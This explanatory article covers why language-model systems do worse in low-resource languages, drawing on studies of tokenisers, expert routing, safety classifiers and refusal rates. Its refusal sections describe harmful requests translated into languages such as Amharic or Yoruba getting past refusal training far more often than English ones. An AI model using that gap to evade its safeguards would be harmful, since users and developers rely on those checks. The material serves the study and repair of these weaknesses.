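# Where language-model systems fail on low-resource languages, unfamiliar domains and individual users

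## The parts of a language-model system and the inputs they rarely saw

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. Few people use one by itself. The assistants that companies sell are systems of several programs. Some fetch documents or facts about the user, some check requests for danger, and others only score answers while the developer trains and tests the model. A component is any part of the system that engineers can build or test separately.

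Developers built most of these components on English text and a familiar range of tasks. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) notes that safety pipelines and benchmarks still largely target English and a few other well-documented languages, on the unspoken assumption that safety carries over to the rest. When a system gives a wrong or dangerous answer to a request in Amharic, a specialist's question or a user whose details it has stored, the fault could lie in almost any component. Researchers disagree about which component fails first, and some suspect that the tests are flawed.

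### One request, part by part

Suppose a nurse in Tanzania asks an assistant, in Swahili, which painkiller is safe with the tablets she mentioned last month.

Before the model runs, two components assemble its context. The user memory stores facts about her from earlier conversations, and without it the model can't tell which tablets she means by "the tablets". A language model usually writes the entries and a search step picks which ones to insert into the prompt, so a memory has little training data of its own and depends on the models used for those steps. The retriever looks up documents, perhaps a guide to drug interactions in this case, and adds the best matches to the prompt. Retrievers commonly convert the question and every document into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Developers train them on pairs of questions and passages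 that answer them, and much of the public data for this comes from English web search.

The tokeniser then splits all the text into tokens, the units a model processes. Developers fit the tokeniser to a sample of text before they train the model. A typical procedure starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so strings that are common in the sample become single tokens while rare ones stay split into several. A tokeniser's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word. If it kept "tablets" as one token but split the Swahili counterpart, "vidonge", into three, its fertility would be 1 for the English word and 3 for the Swahili one.

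The model turns the tokens into internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce an answer one token at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a routing step also chooses which sub-networks process each token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a fair idea of what goes into a current model. Opus 5 was trained on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then post-trained to behave as an assistant. The card also states that output quality varies by language, but gives no figures at that point.

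Refusal is a behaviour of the model rather than a separate program, but it counts as a component because researchers can measure and alter it separately. Models learn it in post-training, typically from examples of harmful requests to decline and harmless ones to answer. Few of those examples are in Swahili. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which reports that safety training rarely happens outside English and, when it does, covers only a handful of high-resource languages.

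A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and the system can use those labels to block a conversation. It might mistakenly flag a nurse's question about doses, for example. To catch cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that works on the model's activations. A separately trained language model then reviews whatever the probe flags and decides whether to block it, taking the probe's output into account. Anthropic trained these classifiers on exchanges that broke its cyber rules, then added attacks from automated red-teamers, which are programs that search for prompts that get past the safeguards. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic describes the training data by type of attack and length of task, but does not mention its language.

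The two stages could fail for different reasons. A probe uses only the model's activations, so if the model represents a Swahili sentence poorly, the probe has little information to use. A classifier that processes the text directly depends on its own training data, which has its own gaps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar stack for cyber misuse, with refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection.

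The nurse never sees the last two components. A reward model scores answers during training, and the developer uses the scores to push the model towards answers that people prefer. The reward model usually learns from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. Anthropic, for instance, engages workers through data platforms to make these choices. If few of the people comparing answers read Swahili, the reward model has little to learn from in that language.

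An automated judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. Often, researchers give a general model a marking scheme without training it to grade. Anthropic, for example, used the older Claude Opus 4.8 to grade Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench, a medical test of 5,000 patient conversations with more than 48,000 marking criteria written by experts. A judge's mistakes affect users indirectly, by changing the published score and therefore what the developer thinks needs fixing.

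### Three kinds of rare input

The nurse's request is awkward in three ways at once: its language, its subject and its dependence on who she is.

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. How little is hard to establish, because developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, therefore fall back on each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The choice is reasonable, since Common Crawl data, usually after filtering by others, has been a primary source of training text for many language models. The study sorts 23 languages into three tiers:

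| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

These tiers are based on the amount of text in a language rather than its number of speakers, so Dutch is in the top tier while Hindi, with many times as many speakers, is in the middle one. Aziz and colleagues call the measure a coarse proxy. Common Crawl calculates its percentages by running an automatic language detector on each page and counting the first language it returns. The detector can identify 160 languages, but the Frontier Model Forum puts the number of spoken languages above 7,000, so the share is unmeasured for most of them. A developer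 who filters the archive or buys other text may also end up with quite different proportions.

Researchers also use the term "low-resource" for different languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives Swahili, Bengali and Javanese as examples. Only Swahili is also in the bottom tier above, so two findings about "low-resource languages" may cover almost entirely different ones. People also mix two well-documented languages in one sentence, or spell one in another's alphabet. These ways of writing are poorly documented, and a count of web pages by main language will largely miss them.

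The second kind of rare input comes from an unfamiliar domain. Domain shift is a difference in subject, genre or task between the data used to build a component and the data it now receives, so the same question can be ordinary for one part of the system and unusual for another. Medicine is not new to a model trained on much of the web, but it may well be new to a classifier whose examples all concern hacking, or to a reward model trained on casual chat. Domains have no agreed measure equivalent to a language's share of Common Crawl, so each study draws its own line between familiar and unfamiliar. Language and domain problems also compound each other, and checking the result is expensive because the Forum wants graders for the high-risk subjects in its brief to have both native fluency and expertise in the field, and few people have both.

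In personalised use, the system answers with stored or stated information about the person asking. The training data contain almost nothing about a typical user, so each user's profile is effectively new to the system. The system can ignore the profile, apply it where it is irrelevant, or give the user a worse answer than it would without one.

### Refusal rate, F1, AUC and kappa

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it should be reported separately for harmful and harmless requests. A model that declined everything would have a harmful refusal rate of 100% but be useless. Aziz and colleagues subtract the harmless refusal rate from the harmful one and call the result selectivity. A model that declines 80 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a selectivity of 75 percentage points, while one that declines everything has a selectivity of zero.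 Zhang and colleagues report the jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer, so lower is better.

F1 grades a yes-or-no labeller, such as a safety classifier or a judge, against a set of correct labels. It combines precision (of the items the labeller flagged, how many it should have flagged) with recall (of the items it should have flagged, how many it did). Aziz and colleagues provide a handy set of real numbers. They used an automated judge to decide whether a model's answer was a refusal, and then had people label 600 of the same answers:

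| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 114 | 13 |
| People: not a refusal | 32 | 441 |

The judge labelled 146 answers as refusals and was right about 114, a precision of 78%. People labelled 127 answers as refusals, and the judge identified 114 of them, a recall of 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 114 / (2 × 114 + 32 + 13), or 0.835. It ignores the 441 answers that neither the judge nor people labelled as refusals. This is useful when the thing to detect is rare, because a labeller cannot get a good score just by labelling the easy negatives correctly.

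Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. In the same table, the judge and the people agree on 555 of 600 answers, or 92.5%. People called 21.2% of the answers refusals, and the judge called 24.3% refusals. Two labellers choosing at random in those proportions would agree 64.8% of the time (0.212 × 0.243 for the refusals, plus 0.788 × 0.757 for the rest). Kappa is the actual gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (0.925 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or 0.787.

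Many components produce a score, then compare it with a threshold to assign a label. AUC measures the quality of the score alone. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 3, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs (all except 4 against 5), so the AUC is 0.83.

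If the classifier flags every prompt that scores above 6, it catches two of the three harmful prompts and raises no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.8. If translating the prompts into another language lowered every score by 3, their order and the AUC would stay the same, but no score would exceed 6 and F1 would drop to zero. A component can therefore score well on one measure and badly on another for the same inputs. When only the threshold is wrong, it can be moved, which is far easier than teaching a model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

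### Which part fails?

One possible explanation is that the problem begins when the system first processes the request. If the tokeniser breaks Swahili into fragments and the model had little Swahili to learn from, every later step works from a poor representation of the request. Failures in the safety components would then result from this earlier problem.

Others blame refusal training. They argue that the model understands harmful requests in other languages well enough but learned to refuse them mainly in English. They also disagree among themselves about whether the model fails to recognise a request as harmful or recognises the harm and answers anyway, because, as Aziz and colleagues point out, both failures look the same in the model's responses.

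Failures may also come from the attached classifiers and graders, which have training gaps of their own and may be weak in the same languages and subjects where the main model needs a check. When an answer relies on documents or a user profile, the error may come from the supplied context. A good model will recommend the wrong painkiller if the retriever returns the wrong leaflet or the memory contains an old prescription.

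Much of the pattern may be an artifact of how failure is measured. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single failure rate combines the model's robustness, the prompt's difficulty regardless of language, and the effects of the language and the translation, so equal scores can have quite different causes.

These answers are compatible, and different systems may well fail in different places. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that it "remains unclear" whether weaker safety outside English comes from the underlying model, the classifiers around it or both, so it wants developers to test the two separately. The Forum's members can inspect every layer of the systems they build, so this admission carries more weight than it would from an outside laboratory.

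## Training data, tokenisers and expert routing as the source of the loss

If a model reads Swahili poorly, the problem affects every later part of the system, so one cause could account for many failures. That would explain why models do badly in the same languages on tests that have little else in common, and why a developer who repairs one safeguard at a time finds that the next one fails in the same languages.

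Translation is a good place to look for such a cause because it requires little beyond knowing two languages. For *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had 15 models translate 3,000 sentences for each of 22 language pairs and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. They could not see how much of each language the models had trained on, so they used a proxy, the share of a tokeniser's vocabulary that appears when it processes text in that language. For Arabic, one Qwen3 tokeniser used 2,469 of its 151,669 tokens, or 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low shares in nearly every model, and translation quality dropped for pairs involving them. The correlation between vocabulary share and translation quality ranged from 0.32 to 0.72, depending on the model.

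Even here, scarcity explains only part of the loss. Translation from Chinese to French scored lower than from French to Italian, although all three languages use a large share of the vocabulary, and for many models quality also fell as the grammars of the two languages differed more. Vocabulary share is also an ambiguous proxy for training data, since a low share for Tamil could mean that the model was trained on little Tamil or that the tokeniser keeps cutting Tamil into the same few fragments.

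### How byte-pair encoding divides up a vocabulary

Most tokenisers use some form of byte-pair encoding, a merging procedure. The developer chooses a vocabulary size, perhaps 200,000 tokens, and the merging stops there, so tokens added for one language effectively leave fewer for others.

Suppose a tiny sample of text contains "the" 900 times, "them" 100 times and the Swahili word "dawa" (medicine) 10 times. At the start, every letter is a token. The pairs t+h and h+e each occur 1,000 times, e+m occurs 100 times, and the three pairs inside "dawa" occur 10 times each. The procedure merges "t" with "h", then "th" with "e", then "the" with "m", recounting the pairs before each new merge. If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, it stops there. "The" and "them" now take one token each, while "dawa" still takes four.

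The tokeniser applies these merges to all later text, and a user cannot change them. Swahili benefits from short merges learned from English, such as "an" or "in", because the two languages share an alphabet. Amharic uses the Ethiopic script, so these merges don't help it. Many tokenisers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An Ethiopic character takes three bytes, so a four-character word starts as twelve tokens and stays that way unless the sample contained enough Amharic to produce some merges.

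Extra tokens take up space, cost money and slow down answers. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 80 in another language, a model that can process 8,000 tokens at once can fit 400 sentences in English but only 100 in the other language. A system that adds stored facts and retrieved documents to the prompt would therefore have to leave some out much sooner. Companies usually charge by the token, so each sentence costs four times as much. The same answer also takes about four times as long, because the model writes one token at a time.

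Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured the actual differences in June 2026 for 11 tokenisers, using translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. Fertility was higher than in English for every language on every tokeniser. These are some of the results for the tokeniser that GPT-5 uses:

| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 |
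| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2.26 | 1.85 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 2.26 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 |
| Bambara | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 |

At these rates, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic.

The ratio compares tokens per word, but languages need different numbers of words to express the same meaning, so Somide isn't quite right to treat it as the extra price of doing so. Zulu often uses one word where English uses several. If a Zulu translation had six words for every ten in English, it would take 16.5 tokens against 12.2, or 1.35 times as many rather than 2.26. The study's yearly bills, such as $1.35 million for a busy Amharic assistant against $183,000 for an English one, are based on the same ratio and are probably too high for languages with long words.

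Developers can reduce these ratios. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text, and the average ratio for the two Ethiopic-script languages fell from 9.26 to 3.24. Google's Gemma 4 has a ratio of 2.47 for Amharic. N'Ko's ratio remains above 8.6 on every tokeniser except Qwen 3's, where it is 5.96. A multilingual label is a poor guide to these ratios, since Cohere's Aya Expanse, which is built for many languages, came seventh of the eleven.

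### Fertility and accuracy

High fertility makes an answer more expensive but not necessarily less accurate, so its link to accuracy has to be tested separately. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of 9,000 multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. The questions cover elementary mathematics, global facts, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics and international law. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

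On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English, and 24 points lower than in French. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may well have smaller gaps.

The researchers then fitted a straight line relating accuracy to fertility for each model in each subject. They left out o1, whose tokeniser they could not examine, which left 50 lines for ten models in five subjects. In all 50, accuracy fell as fertility rose. The steepest line was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where accuracy fell by 18.5 points for each extra token per word. On that line, the model would score 58% in a language with two tokens per word and 40% in one with three.

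The agreement among all 50 slopes is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are estimated from much the same set of languages. If Wolof does badly for a reason unrelated to fertility, it affects every slope. Only 24 slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running 50 tests. In the 24 significant cases, fertility accounted for between 24% and 52% of the variation in accuracy. In 14 of the others, it accounted for less than 10%.

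Scores also varied greatly by subject. In the African languages, o1 averaged 88% on mathematics (99% in English) but only 72% on geography (91% in English). Digits look the same in most of these languages, which may help a model solve a sum when it can only partly parse the wording. But a model that could hardly parse the questions should do badly on both subjects, so the difference also suggests that strong models can parse the language tolerably well and still fail to retrieve what they have learned about the subject.

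The two reasoning models had the smallest gaps, 15 points for o1 and 23 for R1, while the other nine ranged from 25 to 40. Part of this advantage may come from the prompt, which told every model to reply with a single letter and no explanation. The other nine therefore couldn't work through the question before answering, as reasoning models can.

Somide lists the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, as sharing a tokeniser, so both received the same questions split into the same tokens. V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scored 23 points lower, a gap about a third smaller. Evidently, a model can partly make up for whatever harm the tokeniser does.

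### Is it the tokeniser or the lack of data?

A language that is rare in the training text usually gets few tokeniser merges and also gives the model little to learn from. Lundin and colleagues say their correlations cannot separate the two effects.

Somide compared the fertility ratio with GPT-4o's published accuracy in 15 African languages, averaged over three benchmarks, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic has by far the highest ratio, at 7.36, yet GPT-4o scored 59% in it. The model scored 37% in Wolof, which has a ratio of only 1.52, and 42% and 45% in Akan and Lingala, which also have low ratios. Somide concludes that accuracy follows the amount of training text and that fertility mainly affects cost.

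That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the data support. With only 15 languages, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 could have produced this result. The study also did not measure how much text in each language GPT-4o was trained on, so the explanation for Wolof is inferred from its low score.

The finding also conflicts less with *The Token Tax* than it seems to. GPT-4o's five slopes in that study were all negative, but only the one for geography was significant, and it was no longer significant after the correction. The disagreement over fertility counts is more serious. Lundin and colleagues report 2.8 tokens per word for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu, and describe Amharic as intermediate. Somide puts Amharic at almost five times the Swahili figure on GPT-5's tokeniser, and its ratio on Llama 3.1's tokeniser is even higher, at 9.68. At nine tokens per word, the microeconomics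 line for Llama would predict an accuracy below zero. The two studies must be counting tokens or words differently, so a slope from one can't be applied to the fertility figures of the other.

A controlled experiment would train two models that differ only in their tokeniser, holding either the text or the number of tokens fixed. If both models train on the same text, the one whose tokeniser produces more tokens uses more computing power, whereas if the number of tokens is fixed, that model trains on less text.

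Earlier work suggests that the tokeniser has some effect of its own. Lundin and colleagues cite experiments by Ali and colleagues (2024) on European languages, in which the choice of tokeniser affected performance and could raise training costs by 68%. Somide cites Ndomba and colleagues (2025), who found that tokenisers made for particular languages can beat multilingual ones on African-language tasks. Neither finding shows how much of a 30-point gap a better tokeniser would close. The 68% figure is also a better guide to cost than the claim in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. That claim assumes that each training sequence doubles in length, but developers normally cut text into sequences of a fixed length, so twice the tokens means roughly twice the cost.

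The opposite experiment, adding text without changing the tokeniser, has a clearer result. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) took OLMoE, a small open model trained mostly on English, and continued its training on 35 billion tokens drawn evenly from seven languages. They then trained it on about 300 million tokens of one further language at a time: Catalan, Estonian, Marathi, Slovak, Ukrainian or Urdu. They treat these six as low-resource for the experiment, though several have plenty of text online.

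When they updated the whole model in that last step, average accuracy across the six languages rose from 77% to 90% on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Estonian rose from 62% to 82%. So more text can produce a large gain without changing how words are split into tokens. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test where guessing would score 25%, the average rose only from 29% to 32%. OLMoE is small, and 300 million tokens may be enough for it to learn a language's grammar but not to answer questions about a passage.

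### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model can also be less accurate in a language because it sends that language's tokens to the wrong sub-networks, or experts. In each layer, a router scores the experts for every token, the highest-scoring experts process it, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. OLMoE, for example, uses 8 of 64 experts per token in each of its 16 layers. If some experts are particularly useful for arithmetic, the model may get a sum wrong in Swahili when the tokens never reach those experts, even though it can do the same sum in English.

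To compare the routing of two languages, researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of routing that each expert receives in the two languages, and let M be their average. The measure is then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ).

Suppose half of English tokens go to expert A and half to B, while half of Swahili tokens go to A and half to C. The average M is then a half for A and a quarter each for B and C. For English, A adds nothing because its share equals the average, and B adds ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is 0.5. The total for Swahili is also 0.5, so the divergence is 0.5. Identical routing would give 0, and two languages with no experts in common would give 1.

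In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this measure to four open models, using the same passages in English and 12 other languages. They adjusted it because routing concentrates on fewer experts in later layers. Routing for the other languages differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle ones. They suggest that the early layers convert each language into a largely shared representation, the middle layers process it, and the last layers convert the result back into words.

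The curve is clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE shows it for French and Chinese but not for most of the languages it handles poorly. Phi-3.5-MoE routes every language to the same few experts in its first layer, and the researchers found no reason for this. The curve's shape may also depend on training. After Khandelwal and colleagues trained OLMoE equally on seven languages, routing differed between languages least in the first layer and most in the last ones.

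Languages whose expert routing diverged more from that of English in the middle layers also had lower Belebele scores. The correlation was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in GPT-OSS-20B, where it was weakest. For Bambara, in which the models show almost no reading comprehension, routing did not come close to the English pattern in any layer.

The divergent routing in this correlation may instead be a symptom of the model processing the language poorly. A router chooses experts based on a token's activations, so if the model represents a Bambara sentence poorly by the middle layers, odd routing would be expected. The tokeniser also seems to be involved. Khandelwal and colleagues found that languages that shared more tokens had more similar routing in the late layers, and that token overlap predicted this similarity better than language family, grammar or geography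 did. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and have very similar routing, while English and Dutch, though related, share only 9% and have sharply different routing.

Switching experts off gives more direct evidence. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, identified experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that served mainly one language, then blocked them and gave the model maths problems in that language:

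| Language | No experts blocked | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| French | 86.4% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 88.0% |

The model misread the conditions of the problems when the early experts were blocked. With the late experts blocked instead, it often answered correctly but in the wrong language. For French, the share of answers in the correct language fell from 88% to under 4%, while accuracy rose slightly.

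The Swahili result fits the view that most of the trouble lies in the early stages of reading, but the comparisons with French and with the middle layers need some care. French has very few experts of its own, and the middle layers contain few language-specific experts for any language, so there was less to block in both cases. The experiment also shows only that the model relies on these early experts for Swahili, and doesn't explain why the intact model scores 55% in Swahili and 93% in English.

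### How much better routing recovers

If bad routing causes much of the loss, correcting the routing should recover much of it. Bandarkar and colleagues tried correcting it without retraining the model. They first found the experts that the model used far more often for English maths or medical text than for general English. When questions came in other languages, they raised the router's scores for those experts in the middle layers. They tried a gentler version that added half a standard deviation to an expert's score and a stronger one that forced the router to select that expert.

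The last column below divides the gain by the gap between English and the average of the other languages:

| Test | Model | English | Other languages | After steering | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 13% |
| Maths | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.2% | 76.4% | 78.0% | 8% |
| Maths | Phi-3.5-MoE | 88.0% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 5% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 5% |
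| Medicine | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 6% |
| Medicine | Phi-3.5-MoE | 75.5% | 57.8% | 58.8% | 6% |

The gains are small but consistent, and steering just outside the middle layers made the models worse, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that routing causes some of the loss. Results vary widely between languages. Maths scores rose by 9.6 points for Swahili in GPT-OSS-20B and fell by 4.4 for Thai in Qwen3, but each figure comes from only 250 questions. The researchers also tuned the method separately for each model, which can inflate the results. Chen and colleagues used a different steering method on Qwen3-30B-A3B and gained an average of 1.9 points across six languages, mostly because Swahili rose by 7.2 points.

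Training can change the routing more thoroughly. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, ran three small, older models on the same questions in English and in another language, and picked out those that a model got right only in English. They then fine-tuned the model on the other language in the ordinary way, with an added penalty whenever its routing on those questions departed from the pattern that had worked in English. Averages over three tasks and six languages were:

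| Model | Untrained | Steering only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with routing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.9% | 27.1% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3% | 42.4% | 52.1% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.1% | 46.4% | 48.7% | 51.4% |

Steering alone did almost nothing for these models. Adding the routing penalty to ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by a further 2.4 points on average. For two of the three models, that is about as much as ordinary fine-tuning had gained. For maths in Japanese, the study also gives two models' English scores. DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 72.3% in English and 43.7% in Japanese. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the Japanese score to 50.0%, closing 22% of the gap, and the routing penalty raised it to 53.1%, closing another 11%. Qwen1.5-MoE started much further behind, with 88.5% in English and 9.4% in Japanese. Ordinary fine-tuning closed 42%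 of that gap and the routing penalty another 5%.

On these figures, routing accounts for roughly 5% to 13% of the gap between English and other languages. This is closer to a minimum than a full estimate, because steering adjusts only a few experts and the router still selects most of them as before. But routing can hardly be the main cause. In tests by Lundin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 405B, which don't route between experts, scored 40 and 35 points lower in African languages than in English. DeepSeek V3, which does, scored 34 points lower.

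Better routing also seems to help only when the model already has some knowledge of the language. In Bengali maths, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen1.5-MoE's score from 3.2% to 29.5%, and the routing penalty raised it to 32.9%. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, went from 1.9% to 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and stayed at 2.2% with the penalty.

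## Refusal in low-resource languages: failing to recognise harm or failing to act on it

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language because it misreads the request, or because its refusal training was mostly in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that a widely used model's safeguards failed far more often in low-resource languages than in English. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the fix depends on it. Developers may only need to adjust how readily the model refuses if it already recognises the harm, but they have to teach it more of the language if it doesn't.

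### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The harmful requests came from three English collections of openly dangerous or criminal instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. The refusal rates were:

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
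|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The models declined harmless requests slightly more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, where the rate was about 1%. Much of that increase comes from Yoruba, in which Qwen declined 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In Amharic, Qwen declined 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Gemma did far better in some low-resource languages, declining 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, compared with 89.7% in Japanese.

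A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still not help with it. The automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined, so the low refusal rates probably reflect useless answers as well as dangerous ones. The choice of judge also affects the measured rate. When Aziz and colleagues relabelled the same answers with PolyGuard, a guard model, Llama's harmful refusal rate in Korean rose from 50.5% to 95.6%. PolyGuard doesn't support the study's six low-resource languages, but Qwen3Guard, another guard model, supports four of them. In those four, using Qwen3Guard changed the average harmful refusal rate by less than 4 points for every model, so the drop in refusals there is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini.

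All three models are small and date from 2024, so current commercial models may well refuse more reliably. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports tests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests did not assist with the harm. On Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The model declined no harmless requests without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Anthropic ran both tests without its production classifiers, so the results measure the model's own behaviour.

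Those percentages pool all seven languages, four of them high-resource and three medium-resource by the Common Crawl tiers that Aziz and colleagues use, so a test of this kind could easily miss failures in low-resource languages. In Aziz and colleagues' figures, Gemma refused an average of 93.4% of harmful requests across the same seven languages, but only 54.9% in Burmese. Qwen refused an average of 81.2% across the seven, but only 4.4% in Amharic. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the seven languages, but that test did not include Amharic or Burmese.

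Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 207 safety studies published in English and found that only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

### The harmfulness direction

Wang and colleagues (2025) suggested that models refuse less often in low-resource languages because they understand those languages less well and so represent harmful and harmless requests similarly. Aziz and colleagues, who extended Wang and colleagues' dataset, tested this explanation by examining the models' activations.

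At each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a token's activations are a list of 3,584 numbers. The researchers took the list for the last token of each prompt and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless prompts. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A prompt's harmfulness score is the dot product of its activations with v. Suppose there are only two activations, and the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, −1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the harmless average scores −0.2. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, slightly closer to the harmless average.

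Aziz and colleagues calculated the direction from prompts in the ten high-resource languages and used it unchanged to score prompts in the other languages. They also found that the direction has a causal role in refusal.

In low-resource languages, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts mostly did not overlap heavily, although they should have if Wang and colleagues were right. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest results were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had both a high AUC and a low refusal rate, so in these cases the model's activations contained a usable sign of harm that didn't lead it to refuse.

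Harmful prompts, however, scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harmfulness signal in Qwen, refusal in low-resource languages recovered, but they had to strengthen the signal more than in high-resource languages. They conclude that the models recognise harm but fail to act on it.

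"Recognise" may be too strong a word for this. A high AUC means that a researcher who knows what to measure can separate the two sets of prompts. It doesn't mean that the model treats one set as harmful, or that it represents the meaning of each prompt beyond a few alarming words.

### Recalibration as a repair

If the harmfulness signal is present but too low, a lower threshold for refusal should help, and Aziz and colleagues built a fix on that idea. They trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, using ten directions rather than one, and then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the classifier labels a prompt as harmful, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal to make refusal more likely. Otherwise, it steers the model towards answering.

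The table shows average selectivity, the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless one, over the six low-resource languages:

| Model | No repair | High-resource data only | With 32 + 32 local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
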